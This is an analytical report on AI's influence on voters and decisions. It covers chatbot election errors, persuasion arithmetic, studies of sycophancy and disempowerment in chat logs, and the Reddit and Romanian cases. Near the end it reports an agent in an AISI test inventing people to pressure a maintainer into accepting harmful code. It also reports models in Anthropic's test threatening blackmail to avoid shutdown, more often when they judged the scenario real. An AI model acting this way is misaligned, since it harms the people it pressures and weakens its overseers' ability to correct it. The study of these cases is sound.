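| Forum AI, May | Elections | A factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI, May | Elections | An error, a bias or a poor source | 90% |
| Forum AI, autumn | Elections | A factual error | Almost 40% |

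Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when they count the same thing. IFPG found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and de la Fuente's team found 12%. A Princeton University audit that Bode and Groome describe found such answers accurate 92% to 95% of the time, which implies an error rate of 5% to 8%.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose a chatbot gets 98% of its claims right. If an answer contains three claims, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With 20 claims, it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Rebutting a conspiracy theory usually takes more claims than giving a date, which may be one reason the Brennan Center's rate is so high.

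Many of those errors were also harmless. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an answer in which Claude correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. The Brennan Center would count that as an error, but the mistake would not stop anybody from voting. All six chatbots rejected every conspiracy theory, even when the researchers kept pressing. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said this had surprised him.

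Forum AI's results are the hardest to assess. Its 90% figure combines factual errors with political bias and the use of foreign state media. In May it graded the answers with its own AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that AFP's report on the autumn study did not give the number of questions or explain the scoring.

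Error rates also depend on which chatbots a study tests. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in IFPG's study, so an average over all seven chatbots describes none of them well. Anthropic objected that IFPG had partly used a connection to Claude meant for software developers, where some safeguards may be inactive. IFPG replied that an internal comparison with the ordinary website had given similar results. De la Fuente's team used developer connections for five of its six chatbots and asked each question only once, though a chatbot may answer differently the next time. The team also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably raised the error rate.

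IFPG found that 5.9% of answers about voting contained an error that could cause someone to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. This may be the figure that matters most to voters. In one such error, Gemini gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the actual deadline.

A rough calculation suggests how many people such errors might keep from voting. Pew's figure implies that 80,000 of every million adults asked a chatbot about the election. If half of them asked how to vote, and 5.9% of those got a misleading answer, 2,360 people would have been misinformed. If one in ten of those people then failed to vote, 236 votes would be lost. The half and the one in ten are guesses. The lost votes would come from both parties, so they would change the gap between the candidates by less than 236. They might not be evenly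 divided, because accuracy varied by language. In de la Fuente and colleagues' tests, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish.

### Why election results can't settle the question

No one knows how the losing Republican candidates would have done without AI advertising, because an election has no control group. Their losses therefore don't show that the ads don't work. The Democrats won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, and the ads might have raised or lowered the Republican vote by a point without anyone being able to tell.

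Ken Paxton's two races show why election results alone are weak evidence of whether AI ads work. In the Republican primary, an AI ad supporting Paxton showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. In the general election, his campaign and its supporters released several deepfakes of his opponent, Talarico, and Paxton lost. The ads could be judged a success in the first election and a failure in the second, but much else had changed between the two, including the voters.

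Campaigns spend most where they expect a close race, so comparing places with many AI ads to places with few would mix the effect of the ads with whatever made the race close. A campaign could measure this effect by choosing at random which towns see an AI ad, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

A political scientist told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may come to light only much later, and that the people targeted have an incentive to keep quiet. The federal government also scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, and social media companies have cut their safety staff. If few attempts are reported, that may be because few were made or because fewer people were looking for them. A court can also annul a vote over suspected interference, as Romania's did in 2024, without working out how many votes the interference changed.

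The results make a very large effect unlikely. More than 90% of the money for AI ads was on the Republican side, so if the ads had moved voters by ten points, Republicans should have done much better than expected, and they didn't. But the results don't rule out an effect of a fraction of a point, because ordinary polling errors are several times larger.

Fakes might also do damage that doesn't show up in votes. In a poll by the University of California San Diego, about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election. The Brennan Center's researchers got AI tools to make convincing pictures of ballot fraud. Most chatbots then failed to recognise the pictures as fake, including some they had made themselves. If voters come to expect such fakes, a politician caught on camera can more easily claim that the recording is false.

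### The arithmetic of reach

A simple calculation gives an idea of what it would take to change a result by persuasion:

margin shift = 2 × opponent's vote share × share of those voters reached × share who switch × share of the effect that lasts

The 2 is there because a voter who switches takes one vote from the opponent and adds one to the other candidate.

In a hypothetical election with a million voters, half support a campaign's opponent. The campaign uses AI to hold persuasive conversations with 5% of that half, or 25,000 people, and 4% of them switch sides. Those 1,000 switches change the gap between the candidates by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, the change is about 0.07 points.

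These numbers are illustrative. The 4% is close to Rand's estimate of the share of American participants who switched after eight minutes with a chatbot. The one-third figure is the share of the change in ratings that remained after a month in the same experiment. Applying it to votes is an assumption, because votes may be more or less stable than ratings. Fading would hardly matter to a campaign that speaks to people on the day they vote.

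The calculation also leaves out turnout. Persuading a supporter to vote, or an opponent to stay home, changes the gap by one vote instead of the two gained when someone changes sides, but it may be much easier.

Under the same assumptions, a one-point shift requires the campaign to reach 25% of the opponent's voters, or 75% if two-thirds of the effect fades. In a state with four million voters, that means 500,000 or 1.5 million conversations. An AI could hold them all cheaply, but the campaign would first have to persuade that many of its opponent's supporters to talk to the AI. Even if the AI converted one in ten, as Rand reported for Canada and Poland, a one-point shift would still require conversations with 10% of the opponent's voters.

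The difficulty of reaching voters limits AI persuasion more than any lack of skill does. The Talarico video had 850,000 views in a day, far more than most covert operations get, but its viewers watched a clip rather than having an eight-minute conversation, and many may not have been Texans.

In a near tie, even a tiny shift would be enough to change the result. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. About six million people voted there, so a shift of 0.07 percentage points would have been roughly 4,000 votes. But a manipulator would have to know in advance which state would be that close, or pay to influence every state likely to be close.

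### Assistants that already have the audience

A company that runs a popular assistant already has an audience. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. That matches the 25% reach needed for a one-point shift in the calculation above, so chatbots might seem able to cause that shift already.

They would also need several other conditions to be in their favour. The quarter is spread over competing products, and a hidden slant would come from only one of them. Most users don't ask about politics. If only the 8% who told Pew they had consulted a chatbot about the election had a persuasive conversation, and every conversation favoured the same candidate, the calculation gives a shift of 0.32 points. Real answers would probably be less persuasive, because someone who asks for the date of an election would notice a speech about a candidate.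 A slant subtle enough to go unnoticed may also be too weak to convert one person in 25.

The biases of competing assistants could also offset one another. In Forum AI's May study, the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. If every assistant leaned the same way, or one company had nearly all the users, rivals would no longer offset the bias.

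Outsiders can also try to reach a chatbot's users without the help of the company that runs it. Campaigns already write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimization. A chatbot's answer about a candidate may therefore reflect "who worked hardest to get into it", as the Brennan Center's Abdiaziz Ahmed told NPR. This is much cheaper than holding half a million conversations, and it works best in small contests, where a few pages may be most of what a chatbot can find about a local candidate.

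Companies can make such manipulation harder by controlling where their chatbots' answers come from. OpenAI planned to use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and vote counts from the Associated Press in ChatGPT for the midterms, according to Anchor Change. That should help with dates and deadlines, but no organization can supply a correct answer to the question of which candidate would make a better senator.

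## What usage records and incidents show about AI influence on decisions

Companies that run AI assistants have records of far more conversations than any experiment could produce, and many of the people in them are making real decisions about their work, health and families. These records show that people rarely let an AI judge entirely for them, and that those who do have usually asked for its verdict. Officials and judges have also admitted relying on chatbots. In July 2026, an AI agent pressured a stranger without being told to.

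### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which dealt with whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* studies individuals, and defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

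For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort their beliefs. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above wildlife when they don't really see it that way, which would distort their value judgement. Or the person might know what they think but be short of time and send the authorities an AI-drafted comment that says something else, which would distort only their action.

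The researchers couldn't tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small version of Claude first removed conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be relevant, such as most requests for computer code. A larger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential for distorted beliefs was mild if the AI left a mistaken statistic uncorrected and severe if it confirmed a delusion. For actions, the potential was mild if the user asked whether to send a message now and severe if the user left many decisions in different parts of life to the AI.

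| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study, and they varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The potential was also higher when users were in distress, emotionally attached to the AI or dependent on it.

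Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot behaved like Claude and had similar users, about 76,000 of every 100 million daily conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is an easy test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only where the human chose "severe". The system also flagged some users for treating the AI as their master when they had told the AI to call them "Master".

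### Users who ask to be told

Claude distorted beliefs more often by emphatically agreeing with a user's doubtful suggestion, which the user then built on, than by inventing things, which it seldom did. Some users believed relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Other people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

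Anthropic concludes that these users were not being passively manipulated, because they kept asking what to do and usually accepted the answer. The company has an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the patterns in the conversations support it. Nothing in them suggests that Claude had a plan for these users. But an AI that did have a plan, or a company that gave it one, could easily steer a person who sends whatever the AI writes.

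The researchers also looked for signs that people had been affected. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and roughly a tenth of these contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships, filed documents or moved home because of the belief, and most expressed no regret. Of about 13,200 conversations with similar potential to distort actions, only about 2% showed signs that the user's actions had been distorted. These users had often sent an AI-drafted message to a partner or relative and regretted it, with "it wasn't me" a typical complaint.

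Users tended to like the conversations that the researchers worried about. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would miss many of the worst ones, just as it would miss the flattering assistants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

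Ratings also matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. They often do this with a preference model, which predicts which answer people would like best. To find out what such a model rewards, Sharma and colleagues did the following:

1. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over the user's judgement.
2. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt.
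3. They let one of Anthropic's preference models choose the best answer.
4. They checked whether the chosen answers became more or less disempowering as the model had more to choose from.

There was little change in either direction. Training with this preference model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't remove it.

The rated conversations also suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This is weak evidence of a real increase, because as models make fewer ordinary mistakes, people have less reason to send feedback about them, and troubled conversations make up more of the remaining feedback.

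### What other records add

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately and never contacted the users. If a woman asks Claude whether to leave her husband and then leaves him, the log usually ends before her decision. Even if she comes back and says she left, the log can't show whether she would have left anyway. The researchers think their counts of people affected are probably too low, because many people who regret taking advice don't return to tell the chatbot.

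Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the same limitation. The company says transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. The study covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. Around 6% of these users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives, most often about health, careers, relationships or money. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was sycophantic about twice as often when users argued with it, so a user who objects to unwelcome advice may get more welcome advice instead. The company says it trained newer models to resist this, and that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationships.

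Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use its usage records to answer their own questions, and agreed that they could publish results it didn't like. The Stanford University group studied about 250,000 conversations and published its results as *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). More than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, though, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote.

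This is some reassurance that most users remain in charge, even of important work. But Claude sorted the conversations, and the researchers never saw them. Users can also direct work without understanding the result well enough to notice a slant in it.

In a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to OpenAI figures reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. This means a very large number of people in a poor position to judge advice are getting it from a chatbot. We can't tell from these figures whether ChatGPT caused any of these problems, since many people with psychosis would have been ill without it.

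*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) follows 19 such people over a longer period, using logs of about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average had about 82, so a few must have been very long. Nineteen people are too few to show how common such episodes are, but their logs show a build-up over many conversations that a study of single conversations would miss.

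A chatbot can lead a user into a false belief without lying. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mentions almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling collected by the Human Line Project, and uses a mathematical model of a user who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory recommends. Even this user can become confident of something false if the chatbot passes on only the facts that support it. Suppose that four facts support a suspicion and six count against it. A user who hears only the four, and takes them for a fair sample, has good reason to become more suspicious.

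### Officials, judges and executives

Usage records don't identify users, so evidence about people in powerful jobs comes from interviews, court documents and freedom of information requests. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Earlier that year, New Scientist magazine obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

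Both men consulted an AI, but neither case offers evidence that it steered them. Such evidence would have to show that the AI's answers led them to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and that they had no good reasons of their own for the change. Consulting an AI may also improve a decision. A minister who asks a chatbot for objections to a policy, and then discusses them with his staff, may decide better than he would have alone.

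A Colombian case shows how hard it is to establish whether AI influenced a decision, even with a written record. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had to decide whether an insurer should pay all of an autistic child's treatment costs. He asked ChatGPT about the law and included its answers, which agreed with him, in the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court later reviewed the case and accepted that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge's reasoning, because he had reached his decision before consulting it. The ruling might have read much the same if he had consulted ChatGPT before deciding.

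Two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, unknowingly signed orders that AI had helped write and that no one had checked properly. Each withdrew his order in 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors, and each later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee by letter that a member of his staff had used an AI tool. Nobody had tried to influence either court, but a slanted AI summary might have got through in the same way, without false quotations to reveal the problem.

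The clearest case of someone acting on a chatbot's advice involves Changhan Kim, the chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton. He asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying up to $250 million that Krafton might owe under its purchase of an American studio. A Delaware judge, who ruled against Krafton in March 2026, found that the company then followed most of the chatbot's recommendations. The advice contributed to an expensive decision, but Kim had chosen the goal himself.

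No AI in these cases led a powerful person to a goal they did not already have. Such a case might be hard to spot, partly because a person can go from consulting an AI to being steered by it without any obvious moment of change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes in theory how a system that can only give advice gains control as its good answers persuade the user to stop second-guessing it. An official who checks every answer in January may check one in ten by June, so the same bad answer would do more harm in June. A test before the product's release would not measure this, because the user's trust would not yet have developed.

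### Agents that put pressure on people

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can approach strangers. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a computer security exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

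AISI had not told the agent to deceive anybody. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, as it often did to see what a model could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

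The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind.

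The incident is still better evidence than a thought experiment, because the agent chose to pressure a real maintainer as a way to finish its task. It is also evidence that ordinary caution can be enough to prevent harm. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

Anthropic had deliberately created a similar situation in 2025. It gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional business's email account. In the best-known version, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. Instructions not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

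The researchers had written the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid being replaced, and had put the blackmail material directly in front of it. The 96% can't be used to estimate how many AI office assistants will blackmail their managers, because the test doesn't measure how often motive, secret and opportunity will coincide at work. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no case outside a test. An artificial scenario can show that a model is capable of choosing a tactic without being told to, and researchers can change one detail at a time to see what makes the tactic more likely.

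It is also unclear whether the models thought the situations were real. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario seemed real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. If the model's beliefs caused that difference, some tests will underestimate how often it behaves harmfully when it thinks the stakes are real. In AISI's case the maintainer was a real person, but AISI can't tell how far its agent understood that.

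Together, the two cases are good evidence that AI may try to manipulate people without being instructed to. They are much weaker evidence that it would succeed, because the executive in one case was fictional and the maintainer in the other said no.

### Whether developers should set a limit

Developers disagree about whether manipulation is a severe risk that requires its own threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google tests whether its models are approaching the threshold, partly through experiments with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights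 risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company would have to argue in writing that its safeguards were adequate before publicly releasing a model that crossed the threshold.

Google calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google judged that the model had not reached the threshold. The same model changed people's choices about money and policy in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, so reaching the threshold requires more than an ability to influence people.

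OpenAI, by contrast, no longer rates persuasion as a risk before releasing a model. Persuasion was one of four risks rated under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. It dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet the new version's criteria, which include that the harm would be severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules on how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations like those that exposed Bogus Bylines.

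The criterion about remedies is the most doubtful part of this reasoning. A slow influence may be possible to correct at first, but only if somebody notices it. Google makes a similar assumption. It recommends the same security against theft for a manipulative model as for one that helps with cyberattacks, rather than stronger security, because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself. Those reasons are reasonable for a propaganda campaign that journalists can read, but less convincing for private conversations that no one else sees.

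There is still a good argument for a threshold. A threshold obliges a company to test for manipulation before release and to decide in advance, when less money depends on the answer, what result would be unacceptable. Without one, the company may not measure the change when a model becomes considerably more persuasive between versions, as GPT-4o did.

One argument against it is that harm may depend more on the size of a model's audience than on its skill, as it seems to in elections, and a company can't measure in a laboratory how many people its customers will reach. Restricting a large model also achieves little if a small, downloadable one persuades nearly as well. Google allows for this by considering whether rival models with weaker safeguards can already do the same. That makes sense for each company separately, but if they all reason this way, the least careful company can lower the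 standard for the rest.

A threshold for powerful manipulation would also miss most of what Sharma and colleagues found, because Claude needed no unusual skill to tell people what they wanted to hear. Harm of this kind requires monitoring after release, and Anthropic says it has begun tracking, in its newer system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models), whether Claude is honest and preserves users' autonomy when giving advice. Google's manipulation threshold would not cover the agent in AISI's test either, because the threshold concerns people who misuse a model, and nobody was misusing that agent. Google has a separate threshold for models that could undermine human control, but it depends on whether a model can evade oversight, and an agent can pressure a stranger without that ability.

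## Why influence is hard to detect and undo

How far people can undo a harmful influence depends on how soon someone finds it and what it has changed by then. Researchers ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum for four months, and the moderators found out only because the researchers told them. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential vote 12 days after it took place, but two years later Romanians were still arguing about the evidence. In experiments, AI has removed false beliefs about as easily as it instilled them. But outside an experiment, someone first has to find the people who hold a false belief and reach them before they act on it.

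### What there is to undo

Suppose an AI adviser wrongly convinces a town council that its water company is about to fail. The council votes to sell, a buyer gets the company cheaply, and the council dismisses the engineers who used to inspect the pipes. To put this right, the town would have to correct the false belief, reverse the decision to sell, recover the company, and replace the engineers who could have spotted the mistake.

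The belief is probably the easiest of these to reverse. Most of the effect of one persuasive conversation wears off within months, even if nobody corrects the belief. The vote to sell stands until the council votes again, and councillors who have defended the sale in public may not want another vote.

Reversing the transfer is harder because other people now have a stake in it. The buyer may have borrowed money to repair the pipes, or sold the company to someone who didn't know about the mistake. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010 within hours, but Navinder Sarao had been spoofing for years before the authorities went after his profits. Voters can usually replace an official at the next election, but that official's laws and appointments can stay in place.

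Losing the engineers may do the most damage in the long run. Without them the council may never learn that the company was sound, and it will be no better at judging the next piece of advice.

Things don't always get harder to undo in this order. A bank can sometimes recall a payment within the hour, while a person may suspect a colleague for life because of one false story.

### When it pays to wait

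Economists have studied when people should delay a decision that they can't reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the choice between preserving a natural area and permanently developing it. If people may later learn more about the area's worth, they have a reason to wait that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain outcome with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

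The same reasoning applies to the council's original decision to adopt the AI adviser. In an invented example, there is an 80% chance that the adviser is sound and the town will gain 10, and a 20% chance that it is slanted and the town will lose 30. Waiting a year reduces the gain from a sound adviser to 8, because the town misses some of the benefit.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
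| Adopt now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Wait and learn whether the adviser is slanted | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 | 6.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt | 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30 | 0.4 |
| Adopt now, if the council can reverse the harm at a cost of 2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 | 7.6 |

Adopting the adviser now brings an average gain of 2, so a council that looked only at the average would adopt it. But if the council would learn during the year whether the adviser is slanted, waiting is worth 6.4, because it could then reject a slanted one. If it would learn nothing, waiting is worth only 0.4, because it would take the same risk a year later for a smaller gain. The difference, 6.4 − 0.4 = 6, is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

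So waiting is the better choice only if the harm is likely enough to become visible. If q is the chance that a slanted adviser's bias comes to light during the year, waiting is worth 0.4 + 6q, which is more than 2 only if q is above about 27%. A council that fears crude mistakes therefore has a good reason to wait. If it fears a bias designed to go unnoticed, it could wait a year without learning whether the adviser is slanted.

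Waiting may also teach the council little, because much of what people learn about an AI adviser comes from using it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whatever people decide. The council could watch other towns, but if every town waits for the others, none of them will learn this way. The council might do better to try the adviser on decisions it can reverse, though it may check the answers less carefully once the trial is over.

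If the council can reverse the harm for 2, adopting now is the best choice in the table. But the council can reverse only harm it notices. If it noticed the harm only half the time, the average result would fall from 7.6 to 4.8.

The philosopher David Collingridge described a related problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The council could easily drop its adviser in the first week, but after five years it may have no staff who remember how to work without one.

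Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that stay easy to change. The council could keep its engineers, for instance, or pay for a second adviser from another company. In the invented example, being able to reverse the harm for 2 is worth only 1.2 if waiting would have revealed the bias anyway (7.6 − 6.4), but 5.6 if waiting would have revealed nothing (7.6 − 2). Being able to reverse the harm is therefore most valuable when a bias is hard to find in advance, provided that somebody eventually notices the harm.

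### When the people who should object are misled too

Influence on beliefs can be hard to detect because it may change the beliefs that voters, officials and auditors use to judge whether something has gone wrong. A builder who uses cheap concrete, by contrast, doesn't change the inspector's idea of what a sound bridge is.

If the auditors who review the sale of the water company consult the same adviser, they will judge the price against the same false picture of the company's finances and may think the council did well. If local journalists use the adviser for research, their readers will get that picture too. As the influence spreads, it does more harm and fewer people can recognise the harm.

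Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a whole society might fail to respond because rapid growth and apparent prosperity could hide that people were losing influence over the economy. They also suggest that AI could give governments much more power over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for citizens to organise against them.

The argument holds only if the influence reaches nearly everyone who could correct it, which is hard to achieve in a democracy. An opposition party has good reason to show that the council was taken in by bad advice, and a newspaper can win readers with a story its rivals missed. If water bills double, voters can throw out the council at the next election, even without knowing the cause.

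These protections have gaps. Rival parties have little reason to expose a bias that suits all of them, and newspapers that use the same AI model may miss the same story. Elections work best against harm that people can feel and blame on somebody. Elections would do less to stop a slow change in what voters consider a reasonable water bill, and they wouldn't return the company to the town.

The number of people who check a decision matters less than whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose five auditors each have a 50% chance of missing a false valuation. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all rely on the same AI model, so that they either all catch the error or all miss it, the chance is still 50%.

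The argument is therefore most convincing for a country with one ruling party and one main source of information. It is much less convincing where rivals use different sources, but would become more convincing there if everyone came to depend on the same two or three assistants.

### Four months on a Reddit forum

The Reddit forum r/changemyview, where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, had several of these protections. Its rules ban undisclosed AI, and volunteer moderators enforce them. Researchers at the University of Zurich still used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that some of the accounts posed as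 a trauma counsellor, a survivor of sexual assault, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. On the forum, a delta marks a comment that changed somebody's view or seriously challenged it. Human members earn deltas too, so these figures don't show that the AI did better than they did. The researchers later decided not to publish their results, according to a university spokesperson cited in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

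The forum had 3.8 million users, and its moderators learned about the experiment from the researchers themselves, according to Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (2025) claims that no member had flagged the accounts. This claim is hard to verify, and some members may have suspected the accounts without reporting them.

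A platform can block many of the accounts in a campaign without realising that the campaign exists. Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, according to Administrata's repost of the 404 Media article. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other people without telling its owner. Even so, Reddit says it didn't know that an experiment was going on.

This is good evidence that people can argue with an AI for months without anyone discovering the deception. It is weaker evidence about large campaigns, because the researchers posted only about 15 comments a day in a huge forum and reviewed them first. A campaign trying to influence an election would have to post far more, which would give filters and moderators more to find.

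Once the researchers had admitted what they had done, Reddit could ban the accounts and the moderators could warn everyone. But a member who had changed their mind because of a trauma counsellor's comment would still have to work out that the counsellor never existed, and then judge whether the argument was sound without her supposed expertise.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. A poll three weeks earlier had given him 1%, according to Observator News' *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount. Two days later the president's office released intelligence documents about an online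 campaign for Georgescu. On 6 December the court annulled the election while Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, according to International IDEA's *Romania* (2024).

Most of the published evidence concerns social media accounts and money. Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun and is now president, said a TikTok report had identified 27,000 coordinated accounts, according to Fakti.bg's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*. Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence* reports that Georgescu declared no campaign spending, though his TikTok campaign probably cost millions of euros. Observator News reports that videos with his name as a hashtag got 73.2 million views in a week, in a country with about 9 million TikTok users. The authorities say a cryptocurrency trader spent almost a million dollars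 on TikTok in support of Georgescu. The trader says he simply enjoyed giving money to TikTok performers and also happened to support Georgescu.

Little of this has anything to do with persuasive AI, and the case is much better evidence about covert campaigning on social media. The court did object to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", as well as to undeclared funding, according to the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. In November 2026 the court's president said that the ruling had drawn the world's attention to the risks of both, according to Ilie's *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (2026). But fake accounts, paid influencers and unlabelled advertisements are all older than ChatGPT.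 TikTok's recommendation system is a kind of AI and presumably helped to spread the videos, but it isn't a chatbot that argues with voters.

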